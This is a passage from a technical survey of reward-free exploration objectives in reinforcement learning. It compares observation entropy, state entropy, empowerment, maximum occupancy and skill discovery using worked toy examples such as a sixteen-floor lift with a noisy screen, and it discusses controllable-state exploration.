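where the last term is the uncertainty about the state that remains after the agent has seen the image. Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs*, prove the inequality that follows from this: state entropy is at least observation entropy minus average emission entropy. Someone who knows how noisy the sensors are can therefore compute a guaranteed minimum for the agent's real coverage. The minimum can be useless, though. Zamboni and colleagues give the extreme case of a sensor that returns the same reading in every state. Observation entropy is then zero whatever the agent does, so every policy maximises it, including one that never leaves the starting point.

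Now suppose the agent maximises $H(O)$. Shifting a small share of visits from state $j$ to state $i$ changes the observation entropy in proportion to

$$(h_i - \ln \mu_i) - (h_j - \ln \mu_j),$$

with all entropies in nats. At the optimum no such shift can help, so $h_i - \ln \mu_i$ must be the same for every state. This gives the solution that Fickinger and colleagues state:

$$\mu_i = \frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_j e^{h_j}}.$$

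The quantity $e^{h_i}$ is the effective number of images in state $i$, in the same sense that empowerment gives an effective number of outcomes. The agent visits every *image* equally often, so a state with 50 equally likely images gets 50 times as many visits as a state with one.

The formula holds only if the agent can produce every possible visitation distribution, a condition that Fickinger and colleagues leave unstated.

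### Sixteen floors and one television

In a simple example, a lift with 16 floors always goes to the floor the passenger chooses and also lets the passenger stay put. Fifteen floors each have a different, fixed view. On the sixteenth, a screen shows one of 1,024 equally likely images at every step. Every visitation distribution over the floors is feasible, because the passenger can draw each next floor at random with any probabilities.

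The sixteenth floor has an emission entropy of 10 bits, and the other floors have none. There are 1,039 images in all, so the entropy maximiser spends $1024/1039$ of its time, or 98.6%, in front of the screen and about 0.1% on each other floor. Its entropy over the 16 underlying states falls to about 0.17 bits, compared with 4 bits for an agent that divides its time evenly.

The agent that maximises observation entropy reaches 10.02 bits, against 4.63 for an agent that divides its time evenly among the floors. An agent that never leaves the television already reaches 10 bits, so the other fifteen floors together add only 0.02. An algorithm that stops within 0.02 bits of the optimum may therefore never visit any of them. In 1,000 steps, even the exact maximiser misses between five and six of the fifteen on average, while the agent that divides its time evenly visits every floor about 62 times.

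The effect sets in well before the screen has a thousand images:

| Images on the screen | Share of visits to the screen | Observation entropy (bits) | Entropy over the 16 floors (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3% | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 16 | 51.6% | 4.95 | 2.89 |
| 64 | 81.0% | 6.30 | 1.44 |
| 1,024 | 98.6% | 10.02 | 0.17 |

As the score in the third column goes up, the coverage of the building in the last column goes down. A real screen can show far more than 1,024 images. Even a patch of ten by ten pixels, each black or white at random, has about $10^{30}$ possible images. With that patch on the sixteenth floor, the maximiser would go anywhere else less than once in $10^{28}$ steps.

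The passenger can still use the buttons to select any of 16 destinations, so empowerment is 4 bits on every floor. The images add nothing to it because no button affects them. Only about 0.17 of the maximiser's 10.02 bits come from choice, and the rest come from chance.

Some visitation distributions may be unreachable. Suppose the passenger has to leave the sixteenth floor after each step there but can return on the next trip. At most half of all visits can then go to the screen. The maximiser spends half its visits there and divides the rest evenly among the other 15 floors, which gives an entropy of 2.95 bits over the 16 floors. The screen is as attractive as before, but the restriction on movement limits the loss of coverage.

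*Beyond Noisy-TVs* distinguishes a television that is already on from one that the agent switches on by pressing a button. If each press replaces the current image with a random one of the 1,024, and the image otherwise stays the same, the agent controls whether the picture changes but not which image appears. This gives it 0.99 bits of one-step empowerment, slightly less than one bit because a press occasionally draws the same image again. With only two actions, one-step empowerment can never exceed one bit, however many images there are, while the entropy of the picture after a press grows by one bit each time the number of images doubles.

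### A random destination

On the sixteenth floor, only the picture is random, so anyone who knows the emission entropies can subtract them to recover the coverage of the building. Subtraction doesn't work when the environment randomises the state itself. In the three-state environment of Viteri and colleagues, which is about the smallest possible example, every entropy maximiser skips the one informative action.

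The agent begins in a start state and has two actions, TEST and RANDOM. Each action leads to one of two other states, $x_0$ or $x_1$, where the agent then stays for good. There are two possible worlds. TEST always leads to $x_0$ in world 0 and to $x_1$ in world 1, while RANDOM leads to either state with equal probability in both worlds. The agent sees which state it is in but is not told which world it is in.

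Let $p$ be the probability that the agent opens with TEST. Under the discounted state visitation distribution, the start state has weight $1-\gamma$, the state that TEST leads to has weight $\gamma(1+p)/2$, and the remaining state has $\gamma(1-p)/2$. Write $B(u)$ for the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $u$. The state entropy is then

$$H(d_\pi) = B(\gamma) + \gamma\,B\!\left(\frac{1+p}{2}\right).$$

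The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is largest when the coin is fair, which requires $p = 0$. So every entropy maximiser picks RANDOM, in both worlds and for every discount. With $\gamma = 0.9$, RANDOM scores 1.37 bits and TEST scores 0.47.

Both worlds produce a fair draw followed by an endless stay, with the same probabilities, so guessing the world from the record is right only half the time, however long the record is. Making the agent more patient by raising $\gamma$ towards 1 does not help, because the agent can never go back and try the other action.

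The result depends on two choices in the set-up. First, Viteri and colleagues compute the entropy separately within each world. If they instead averaged the visits over two equally likely worlds and then took the entropy, TEST would look like a fair draw too, and all policies would tie, so the agent would have no reason to avoid TEST or to choose it. Second, the result concerns a single run of the finished policy. An agent that trains over many runs, with a reset after each, might well try TEST along the way, but Viteri and colleagues treat that as a different setting.

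Suppose now that the agent knows it is in world 0. There is nothing left to find out, and the example becomes one about control. TEST takes the agent to $x_0$ for certain, while RANDOM takes it there half the time. If the agent picks RANDOM with probability $q$, it ends in $x_1$ with probability $q/2$, and the mutual information between action and outcome is

$$I(A;S') = B(q/2) - q.$$

This is largest at $q = 2/5$, where it equals $\log_2(5/4)$, or 0.32 bits, which is the empowerment of the start state. It is low because no action leads reliably to $x_1$, although the agent can guarantee the other outcome.

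The entropy maximiser always picks RANDOM, so $q = 1$ and the mutual information is $1 - 1 = 0$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it has 1.37 bits of coverage, of which 0.47 come from time, 0.90 from chance and none from choice. An agent that used the most informative probabilities would get 0.29 bits from choice but only 1.12 bits of coverage in total. The entropy maximiser therefore gains 0.25 bits of coverage by giving up control.

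Correcting for emission entropy would not change any of these numbers, because each state looks the same on every visit and so has zero emission entropy.

### Noise that is the same everywhere

Go back to the building and put the same kind of screen on all 16 floors. Observation entropy goes up a great deal, but the best policy is the one that divides its time evenly, exactly as it would be with no screens at all. If the noise has entropy $h$ in every state and doesn't hide the state, the identity becomes

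$$H(O) = H(S) + h.$$

The extra term is the same for every policy, so any policy that maximises $H(S)$ also maximises $H(O)$, even when the environment rules out some visitation distributions. An exact maximiser responds only to differences in emission entropy between states, since it visits states $i$ and $j$ in the ratio $e^{h_i - h_j}$ when every distribution is feasible. Noise is a trap when it is local, because the agent can then move to it and stay there.

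Practical methods are not exact, however. With camera images an agent almost never sees the same observation twice, so it can't count visits, and it has to estimate entropy from distances instead. RE3, the method that Seo, Chen and colleagues (2021) propose in *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration*, is a good example. A neural network with random weights, fixed from the start, turns each observation $s_i$ into a short list of numbers $y_i$. The agent then looks through its stored experience for the $k$-th closest list, $y_i^{k}$ (in the main experiments $k$ is 3), and earns

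$$r(s_i) = \ln\left(\lVert y_i - y_i^{k} \rVert + 1\right).$$

The reward increases with the distance from an observation to its nearest past observations, so the agent gets a larger reward for reaching an unusual observation than for returning somewhere similar to where it has been. The average logarithm of these distances is, up to constants, a standard estimate of entropy. Seo and colleagues keep the network fixed so that the distance between two given observations doesn't change during training.

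Noise in every state can ruin this estimate without moving the true optimum. Suppose each list consists of the agent's position plus 100 independent noise values, each with a standard deviation of 1. Without the noise, two visits to the same position are at distance 0 and two visits one unit apart are at distance 1, which give rewards of 0 and 0.69. With the noise, these distances are typically 14.14 and 14.18, which give rewards of 2.717 and 2.720. The noise also makes the distance vary by about 1 from one pair of visits to the next, which hides the difference of 0.04.

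With enough data the constant would separate out again, but the amount of data needed grows very fast with the number of noise values. The estimate can also be wrong in a more harmful way if the random network happens to amplify the noise more in some scenes than in others. Distances in those scenes will be larger, so the agent will get more reward by going there. Noise that is the same everywhere would then attract the agent to particular places, as a local television does.

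### Experiments with local noise

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a master's thesis with browser demonstrations of idealised learning agents, includes an early test. Three of the agents have no external reward and seek knowledge instead. Each keeps a list of possible environments with their probabilities, and plans six steps ahead by simulation. The Kullback–Leibler agent earns reward for reducing its uncertainty about which environment it is in. The Shannon and Square agents earn reward for observations to which they gave a low probability. In a deterministic world the two kinds of reward are much the same, because an observation can be surprising only if the agent was unsure which environment it was in.

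Aslanides put the agents in a ten-by-ten maze with a noisy tile next to the starting square. The tile produced random observations from a set so large that each was less likely than anything else the agents could expect to observe. The Shannon and Square agents stopped exploring and watched the tile, which Aslanides calls being "hooked on noise". The Kullback–Leibler agent ignored it and explored normally. The thesis reports the results of this run only as curves.

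A separate test without the tile gives a rough baseline. Its only randomness was a dispenser that gave a reward three quarters of the time. With the more flexible of two world models, the Kullback–Leibler agent visited 98.8% of the reachable squares within 200 steps, averaged over 50 runs, compared with 86.9% for the Square agent and 72.7% for the Shannon agent.

This is evidence about local noise, but not quite about coverage. Aslanides calls the Shannon and Square agents entropy-seeking, but they seek entropy in their forecast for the next observation, not in the states they visit. They belong with the curious agents, and a television playing a fixed loop would stop attracting them once they had learned the loop.

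Fickinger and colleagues ran a similar test in 2021 with neural networks. Their mazes had four rooms, some empty and some with lights that changed colour at random, and the agent saw only a small window around itself. They counted the rooms each agent visited. An RND agent explored more slowly and less thoroughly than one trained with their own algorithm, Adversarial Surprise, in which one policy is trained to increase surprise and another to reduce it. They explain RND's result by treating it as an observation-entropy maximiser that follows the $e^{h_i}$ formula. This is a simplification, because RND's reward fades as observations become familiar, as they report in their own video game tests. They also plotted only the best three of six training runs for each method, so their curves show best-case performance.

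In that study, some of the mazes had a switch that stopped the lights from changing, but the RND agent never learned to press it. Pressing the switch is one of the few ways an agent can control the noise in such a maze, and a reward for novelty gives it no reason to do so.

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) shows how noise can inflate a coverage score. It compares RND with SGCRL, a method that trains an agent to reach a given goal, in a grid with a noisy television in one room. Different television readings count as different states, which brings the total to 371. The RND agent covered 0.91 of these states and the SGCRL agent 0.36, but RND also spent two to four times as long in the television room. The noise reduced RND's success at reaching the goal by about 11%, slightly more than the drop of about 8% for SGCRL. Coverage here is a count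 of distinct states rather than an entropy, but noise inflates both in the same way.

### RE3 and noise all over the screen

In *Dynamic Bottleneck for Robust Self-Supervised Exploration*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested RE3, a method that does aim at state entropy. They reimplemented it because the original combined its entropy reward with the game score. They then trained it on Atari games with the entropy reward alone and used the game score only to evaluate the result.

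RE3 did reasonably well in the unmodified games, but its scores fell sharply when Bai and colleagues laid boxes of random noise over the picture. They suggest that the noise raises the entropy of the state and so misleads the agent. Their own method, which learns to discard whatever doesn't help to predict the next observation, still performed well on the same games.

That explanation is incomplete. The boxes lie over the screen, not at any particular place in the game, so the agent can't seek or avoid them. If they were independent of the game and hid nothing, they would raise the entropy equally for every policy, and the best policy would stay the same. The damage must therefore have another cause. Large patches of noise could easily swamp the distance estimate, especially since RE3's random network never learns to ignore them. The boxes may also have hidden things that mattered. Bai and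 colleagues note that in Breakout, a game about hitting a ball with a paddle, a box easily hides the ball, and their own method failed there too. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations. It also measured points rather than coverage, so it doesn't show how widely the RE3 agent moved through each game.

Bai and colleagues also tried a milder disturbance, adding a little noise to every pixel. It had only a limited effect on the methods they tested, and their own method improved slightly in two games, perhaps because the noise made the training data more varied. Unfortunately, they did not run RE3 under those conditions, which would have tested the distance estimate more cleanly because the noise hides little of the image.

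RE3 was tested with sticky actions, a standard way to make Atari games less predictable. At each step, the game repeats the agent's previous action with probability 0.25 instead of executing the new one. RE3 was robust to this. Sticky actions make the agent's control less reliable, but they add no new images to the screen and are equally likely in every part of the game.

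## Control with little coverage

An agent can also have a lot of control while visiting very few states. For example, an agent in a hall with 16 rooms opening off it can enter any room or stay where it is, and from a room it can stay or return to the hall. One-step empowerment is $\log_2 17$, or 4.09 bits, in the hall and 1 bit in each room.

In *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019) equate maximising empowerment with looking for the state where the agent has the most control. A greedy controller, which always moves to the highest-scoring state within reach, goes to the hall and stays there. In the long run it has 4.09 bits of empowerment and zero state entropy, while an agent that divided its time evenly among the 17 places would have 4.09 bits of state entropy.

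The result depends on the horizon. Over two steps, an agent in a room can reach any of the 17 places through the hall, so every place has 4.09 bits of empowerment and a greedy agent has no reason to prefer one over another. If it breaks ties at random, it wanders through the building, spends 35% of its time in the hall and reaches 3.54 bits of state entropy. That coverage comes entirely from the tie-breaking rule, since an agent that stays put when its options tie would never leave its starting place.

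### The maximum occupancy principle

*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) treats a kind of coverage as the whole aim of behaviour. In this theory, food and safety are worth having because an agent that starves or gets eaten can't go on moving, whereas most theories treat movement as a way to get rewards such as food. The designer therefore has no reward function to get wrong, and the agent doesn't have to decide separately when to stop exploring.

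The agent is supposed to occupy paths, meaning sequences of actions and states. Suppose that following a path of probability $p$ brings a gain $C(p)$. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues require that the gain be larger for less likely paths, that it vary smoothly with $p$, and that the expected gain from a path be the sum of the expected gains from its parts. They prove that only entropy meets these conditions, which leads to the per-step reward of the maximum occupancy principle, a weighted sum of action entropy and environmental randomness. In a deterministic environment with an action weight of 1, the best achievable value of a state satisfies

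$$V(s) = \ln \sum_a e^{\gamma V(s_a)},$$

where $s_a$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. The agent takes each action with probability proportional to $e^{\gamma V(s_a)}$. It never rules an action out completely, but it favours actions that leave many paths open afterwards.

In the building with 16 rooms, the solution is simple when $\gamma$ is very close to 1. From the hall, the agent stays with probability 1/5 and enters each room with probability 1/20. From a room, it returns to the hall with probability 4/5. The table compares it with the other agents, with entropies in bits:

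| Agent | Time in the hall | State entropy | Action entropy per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, one-step empowerment | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy, two-step empowerment, random ties | 35% | 3.54 | 2.07 |
| Maximum occupancy | 50% | 3.00 | 2.32 |
| Even coverage | 6% | 4.09 | 0.55 |

The maximum occupancy agent varies its actions the most, but it doesn't spread its visits the most evenly. An agent that never lingers in the hall has to stay in each room for 16 steps on average to spend equal time everywhere, and its actions hardly vary for most of that time.

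### Four rooms and a pole

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared the two principles in an arena of four rooms joined by narrow openings. Each room is five squares by five and has food in the corner farthest from its openings. An agent can step in any of eight directions or stand still. Every step uses one unit of energy, and the agent dies when it runs out.

The empowerment agent started with 30 units of energy in the centre of a room. At each step it moved to the reachable square with the highest five-step empowerment, breaking ties at random. It ended up moving back and forth between the middle of the room and the food. The maximum occupancy agent, in runs of 50,000 steps, entered all four rooms and visited every square unless the food gave very little energy. An agent that moved at random starved before it had seen much of the arena.

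The same contrast appeared with a pole hinged to a moving cart, where a run ends if the pole tilts more than 36 degrees or the cart reaches the end of its track. The upright position has the highest empowerment, because small pushes there lead to very different outcomes. The empowerment agent kept the pole near upright with constant small corrections. The maximum occupancy agent swung it through a wide range of angles and used much more of the track.

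These runs support the claim that greedy empowerment covers little, but they don't show that the objective is the cause. The maximum occupancy agent had a discount of 0.99, so it planned about 100 steps ahead. The empowerment agent scored squares by their empowerment over five steps and chose only its next move. An agent that planned for high empowerment over a long future might have left its first room, although in the building with 16 rooms it would still stay in the hall. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show the empowerment agent's visits only as a heat map, so the size of the gap in coverage is unclear.

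Their best evidence for occupancy as an aim comes from a game in which a mouse has to get past a cat to reach its food, which it can do by leading the cat around an obstacle. They trained one mouse to maximize occupancy and another on a reward for staying alive, and added enough randomness to the second mouse's actions to give both the same average lifetime. The maximum occupancy mouse circled the obstacle in both directions about equally often, while the other went clockwise in up to 90% of its circuits, so the first mouse had a wider repertoire even though both survived equally long on average.

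The principle needs some danger or constraint to produce interesting behaviour. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that in open, uniform space it reduces to a random walk, which covers ground slowly.

### Skills that an observer can tell apart

Skill discovery trains many behaviours at once, each selected by a label $Z$ that the agent draws at the start of a run. Training maximises the mutual information between the label and the states $S$ that the agent visits, which has two equivalent forms:

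$$I(Z;S) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S) = H(S) - H(S \mid Z).$$

The mutual information, $H(Z) - H(Z \mid S)$, is large when there are many labels and an observer can tell from a state which label the agent drew. The best-known method of this kind is DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), by Eysenbach and colleagues. It trains a classifier to predict the label from the state and rewards the agent when the classifier predicts it well. The true probability of each label given the state is unknown, so the classifier's accuracy gives only a lower bound on the mutual information.

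The mutual information between states and labels can be written as $H(S) - H(S \mid Z)$, which is large when the agent's states vary a lot overall but each label leads to a predictable subset of them. Methods based on this form estimate state entropy explicitly and reward the agent for it. For a random walker that ignores its label, the mutual information is zero, whether it is written this way or as $H(Z) - H(Z \mid S)$.

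High skill information implies some control, since the agent must go to different places for different labels, but coverage can still be very low. *CIC* (Laskin, Liu et al., 2022) gives the example of an agent with four skills on a ten-by-ten grid. Suppose each skill takes the agent to a different neighbouring cell. The four labels are equally likely, so $H(Z)$ is 2 bits, and the cell determines the label, so $H(Z \mid S)$ is zero. The mutual information is therefore 2 bits, the most that four labels allow, so the agent has maximised its objective while leaving 96 of the 100 cells unvisited.

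Switching to the other form doesn't help because it has the same value, with $H(S)$ equal to 2 bits and $H(S \mid Z)$ equal to zero. Laskin and colleagues expect that an agent rewarded for $H(S)$ would roam widely at first, but could return to the neighbouring cells once its classifier became accurate.

Now suppose each skill instead spreads its visits evenly over its own quarter of the grid. $H(S)$ rises to $\log_2 100$, or 6.64 bits, but $H(S \mid Z)$ rises to $\log_2 25$, or 4.64 bits, so the mutual information is still 2 bits. The agent gets the same score whether it visits four cells or all 100. *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (Le Tolguenec, Teichteil-Konigsbuch and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument with two sets of four skills in a maze. Each skill occupies one cell in the narrow set and two in the wide set, and both sets score $\log 4$.

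Mutual information does guarantee a minimum of coverage, because it can't exceed $H(S)$. With 100 labels, the agent can reach the maximum on this grid only by giving every cell its own skill. Laskin and colleagues point out that it would then have just memorised the grid.

In practice, they found that DIAYN's skills for simulated walking robots were mostly frozen poses. An observer can easily tell the poses apart, but none of them takes the robot anywhere. They suggest that DIAYN had looked better in earlier tests because those runs ended as soon as the robot lost its balance, which gave the agent an indirect signal that balance mattered. With a one-legged hopping robot, DIAYN learned varied behaviour under that rule but scored almost nothing when every run lasted 1,000 steps.

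### Two ways to widen the skills

Laskin and colleagues propose two changes in Contrastive Intrinsic Control (CIC). They replace the short list of labels with a vector of 64 continuous numbers, so the number of skills limits the mutual information less tightly. They also reward the agent for the entropy of its state transitions. The information about skills is no longer part of the reward. It only trains a network that measures how similar transitions are, and the agent tries to spread its behaviour widely according to that measure.

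Each method trained for two million steps without a task, then had 100,000 steps to learn each of 12 robot tasks. On a scale where 1 is expert performance, CIC scored 0.77, DIAYN 0.40 and the best earlier skill method 0.43. APT, which rewards entropy in the same way but learns no skills, scored 0.65. So most of the improvement over DIAYN seems to come from rewarding coverage, with a smaller contribution from learning skills. Adding the classifier's output back into CIC's reward lowered its average on eight of the tasks from 0.78 to 0.62. These scores are for learning tasks, though, and don't measure coverage directly.

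Le Tolguenec and colleagues train a small set of skills to reach rarely visited states. Their method, LEADS, estimates how often each skill will visit any given state from any starting point, with later visits counting for less. For each skill, it then picks a target state that the skill is likely to reach but that the other skills, and all earlier versions of the skills, have rarely visited. It trains the skill to visit that target more often. They acknowledge that this gives up the guarantee of maximising a lower bound on mutual information.

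Each method's coverage is the number of distinct cells it visited using six skills, as a percentage of the best run. In the hardest maze, LEADS reached 90.8% and DIAYN 43.8%. With a robot arm that slides a puck, the figures were 91.3% and 52.2%. But with a robot finger that turns an object, CSD, another skill method, reached 93.0% and LEADS 81.6%.

The same experiments show that skill information needn't lead to poor coverage. DIAYN covered more than RND, which rewards novelty and learns no skills, in all six environments. In the hardest maze, RND covered only 30.8%. Although skills that stay close to the start can satisfy the objective, training won't necessarily find them.

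### A display and an alarm

Empowerment also doesn't account for what the agent's control is good for. In the alarm machine of Viteri and colleagues, the alarm will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with its display. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display off, while playing keeps it on. Either way, the agent will hear the alarm if it rings.

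The display shows a digit and a colour. The agent's choice of button sets the digit, and a fair coin sets the colour. If the agent chooses both digits equally often, there are four equally likely results, or 2 bits of entropy. Once the button is known, only the colour's 1 bit of entropy remains. An agent with a working display therefore has the difference, 1 bit, as its empowerment whenever the next observation comes from the display.

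Observations from the display alternate with observations of the alarm, which the agent can't influence. So an agent that inspects with probability $s$ has an average one-step empowerment of

$$\frac{1-s}{2}$$

bits per step in the long run. This is highest at $s = 0$, so every empowerment maximiser skips the inspection. Viteri and colleagues prove the same for any fixed number of steps and for any discount below 1. The agent keeps its power to change a digit and gives up the one reading that would have told it which world it is in.

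How much information an agent loses by skipping the inspection depends on whether we measure the average or the worst case. Suppose the alarm is as likely to ring as not, and each further delay is half as likely as the one before. After ten silent checks, the chance that the alarm will still ring is 1 in 1,025, so on average an agent that keeps listening recovers nearly all the missing information. But Viteri and colleagues judge a policy by its worst case, and however long the agent listens, there is a possible alarm that rings later. An agent that skipped the inspection can't do better than chance at telling a world with that alarm from one where the alarm never rings.

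The display also adds variety, so this isn't an example of low coverage. An agent that sets the two digits equally often has 1.55 bits of observation entropy in the long run, while an agent that inspects has almost none. Both empowerment and coverage favour the display, and neither measures what the agent learns. Maximum occupancy and skill discovery don't solve the problem either. In separate small environments, Viteri and colleagues show that an agent that maximises occupancy may read an informative signal in only a third of its runs, and that the best DIAYN policies read one in at most half.

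Empowerment counts distinguishable outcomes and gives them all the same weight, so one bit of control over a digit adds as much as one bit of control over whether the alarm goes off would. This equal weighting becomes a larger problem when empowerment is used as a measure of power.

### Whether empowerment can drive exploration

Pursuing empowerment might still lead an agent to explore. To control its future observations, the agent has to know what its actions do, and it can learn this only by trying them. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Massari, Biehl and colleagues, 2021) attributes this conjecture to Salge and colleagues and tests it.

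The experiments used three small grid worlds in which the agent receives a reward only at the very end, for example after finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. The baseline agent learned from that reward alone. A curious agent received an extra reward for observations that its network compressed poorly, which are usually unfamiliar ones. The empowerment agent trained two networks to predict the next observation, only one of which received the agent's action as input. Its extra reward was the difference between their errors, which is large when the action strongly affects the next observation.

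Massari and colleagues trained each agent ten times in each world and recorded how many time steps it took to solve the task reliably. Runs that never succeeded counted as ten million steps. The averages, in thousands of steps, were:

| World | Baseline | Curious | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rooms with closed doors | 6,700 | 330 | 670 |
| Key and locked door | 2,800 | 1,200 | 2,700 |
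| Corridor with key and ball | 250 | 280 | 210 |

The empowerment reward clearly helped in the world with three rooms, where it cut the average time by a factor of ten. It made no detectable difference in the world with the key and locked door. It did better than the baseline in the corridor, with a p-value of 0.041, but this is weak evidence because Massari and colleagues chose the direction of their one-sided tests after looking at the plots. A two-sided test would give about 0.08.

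The study supports a narrower claim than the conjecture. All the agents received the task reward, so it doesn't show what empowerment would do alone, and speed at a task is only indirect evidence of coverage. The extra reward also only roughly approximates empowerment. It depends on the actions the agent actually takes, and Massari and colleagues need three assumptions to connect it to empowerment itself.

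*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) compares agents in a grid world with no task reward. The world has solid floor, walls, ice on which the agent moves at random, and lava that ends the run. The agent starts in a corner room with a narrow exit beside the lava. It is rewarded for novelty, for information gain (how much a new observation would improve its model of the world), for one-step empowerment, or for information gain and empowerment together. Each agent built its model by counting what happened after each action, over 10,000 steps and five runs.

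The empowerment agent stayed in its starting state and never died. The information gain agent discovered the most but died often, because it kept returning to the ice to study movements it could never learn to predict, and slid into the lava. An agent that received the sum of the two rewards explored most of the world and had a better ratio of discoveries to deaths.

The set-up explains why empowerment alone failed so completely. The agent's model initially treats every outcome of every action as equally likely, so an untried state appears to have no empowerment. The agent can step forward, turn left or turn right. After it has tried each action once on solid floor, the model assigns about 99% probability to the observed results, and the empowerment estimate rises to nearly $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, the maximum for three actions. This is possible even facing a wall, because staying in place,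 turning left and turning right are three distinct outcomes. The agent therefore reaches the highest possible score without taking a step, while the places it hasn't been appear to offer nothing. This is the reverse of the conjecture, because the agent's ignorance makes it stay where it is.

Mantiuk and colleagues also tested Dreamer, an agent that learns its own representation of the world from images. Driven by empowerment, it explored the whole starting room but never got through the exit. They then trained it in four kinds of world, which were harmful or harmless and predictable or random, and tested it in new worlds with a task reward. Novelty and information gain worked better in the predictable worlds, and empowerment worked better in the random ones. Combining empowerment with information gain usually matched or beat either reward alone, but the benefit was smaller than for the simpler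 agent. They report these comparisons mostly as plots.

The difference between the worlds is consistent with what empowerment rewards. In a predictable world, the Dreamer agent settled in open areas away from walls and lava, or near its starting point, where its options stayed open without effort. In a random world, where moving obstacles could remove those options at any time, it kept roaming to preserve its influence. The information gain agent stayed near the start in the random world and observed the moving obstacles.

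## Visiting a state by luck and reaching it on demand

Empowerment measures how many outcomes an agent can bring about, but not which ones. In another strand of reward-free exploration, the agent must find the states it can reach on demand and learn a policy for reaching each one. A state reached only by luck doesn't count, because the agent can't return to it at will.

Lim and Auer (2012) proposed this task in *Autonomous Exploration For Navigating In MDPs* as a restricted setting for systematically evaluating autonomous learning. The agent starts in a fixed state $s_0$ and receives no reward. A reset action returns it to $s_0$ from any state. The designer chooses a radius $L$, and the agent must learn to reach the states within $L$ steps of $s_0$ on average.

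For a policy $\pi$, let $\tau_\pi(s)$ be the average number of steps from $s_0$ until the agent first reaches state $s$, including any steps it loses to failed attempts and resets. The state is $L$-controllable if

$$\min_\pi \tau_\pi(s) \le L.$$

Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues (2020) use "controllable" instead of "reachable" in *Improved Sample Complexity for Incremental Autonomous Exploration in MDPs* because researchers often call a state reachable if some policy has "a non-zero probability to eventually reach it". Controllability is stricter and requires "a policy that consistently reaches the state" within $L$ steps on average.

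In their example, the start state leads at random to one of several middle states, all of which lead to the same final state. With ten middle states, the agent always reaches the final state in 2 steps. To reach one particular middle state, it has to keep resetting to the start and trying again until it lands there, which takes 19 steps on average. With $L = 3$, the final state is controllable and the middle states are not, even though the agent passes through one of them every time it goes to the final state.

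### A gamble and a long walk

Suppose an agent can gamble at $s_0$ to reach a prize state. The gamble works with probability 0.01, and otherwise the agent lands in a dead end and has to reset. On average it fails 99 times before it succeeds. Each failure takes 2 steps, one for the gamble and one for the reset, and the success takes 1, so reaching the prize takes $99 \times 2 + 1 = 199$ steps on average. Another state lies at the end of a corridor, which the agent can always reach in 150 steps. With $L = 150$, the end of the corridor is $L$-controllable and the prize is not.

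The two states have similar visit counts. In 10,000 steps, an agent that keeps gambling visits the prize about 50 times, and an agent that keeps walking the corridor and resetting reaches the end 66 times.

Expected time doesn't separate them cleanly either, because it mixes distance with unreliability. The prize is one step away but hard to hit. The end of a 199-step corridor is far away but certain, and it has exactly the same expected time. The probability of success within a deadline tells them apart. In $n$ steps the gambler gets $n/2$ attempts, rounded up, so it succeeds with probability $1 - 0.99^{\lceil n/2 \rceil}$:

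| Deadline (steps) | Prize, by gambling | End of 150-step corridor | End of 199-step corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| 150 | 53% | 100% | 0% |
| 199 | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| 597 | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Which state is easier to reach depends on the deadline. With 100 steps left, only the gamble can succeed, while with 150 steps the shorter walk is certain to succeed. An agent that gambles must allow 597 steps to be 95% sure of getting the prize, three times the average.

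The reset makes the gambler's results look better, because a failed attempt only loses time. If a failed gamble broke the robot, it would get only one attempt, so its probability of success would be 1% whatever the deadline, and its expected time to success would be infinite. That 1% is the prize's attainment probability, and some measures of power add up such probabilities over many goals.

### Why the set has to grow step by step

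Lim and Auer showed that finding every $L$-controllable state can take a number of steps exponential in $L$. The search can take this long because the agent can reach some states reliably only by passing through others that it can't reach reliably.

For example, suppose every trip begins with ten coin tosses, each of which sends the agent left or right at a fork, and it ends up in one of 1,024 rooms. Every room has two buttons. One leads to a goal and the other to a dead end, and the correct button differs from room to room. An agent that knows the correct button in every room reaches the goal in 11 steps every time, so the goal is $L$-controllable for $L = 11$. But the agent has to learn the buttons room by room, and it can't choose which room to practise in. If it guesses, it needs 23 steps on average. To get the average down to 12, it has to know the correct button in about 870 rooms.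 Each extra toss makes the route one step longer and doubles the number of rooms.

Lim and Auer therefore ask the agent to find only the incrementally $L$-controllable states. In *Layered State Discovery for Incremental Autonomous Exploration* (2023), Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues show how to construct this set. The construction starts with a set that contains only $s_0$. It adds every state that the agent can reach within $L$ steps on average by a policy that resets whenever it leaves the set, then repeats this with the enlarged set until no more states can be added.

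In the corridor, this adds one state per round, so the far end joins in round 150. In the maze of coin tosses with $L = 11$, it adds the two places after the first toss, which take 3 steps on average, and then the four places after the second, which take 9. It stops there because the places after the third toss take 21. The agent avoids having to learn the 1,024 rooms but never learns to reach the goal. In the example with ten middle states and $L = 3$, the set never grows beyond the start, although the final state is always 2 steps away. So the incremental set can leave out states that a well-informed agent could always reach.

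### What the algorithms return

When the agent finishes exploring, it returns a set of states and a policy for reaching each one. With high probability, the set contains every incrementally $L$-controllable state and no states that are much farther away.

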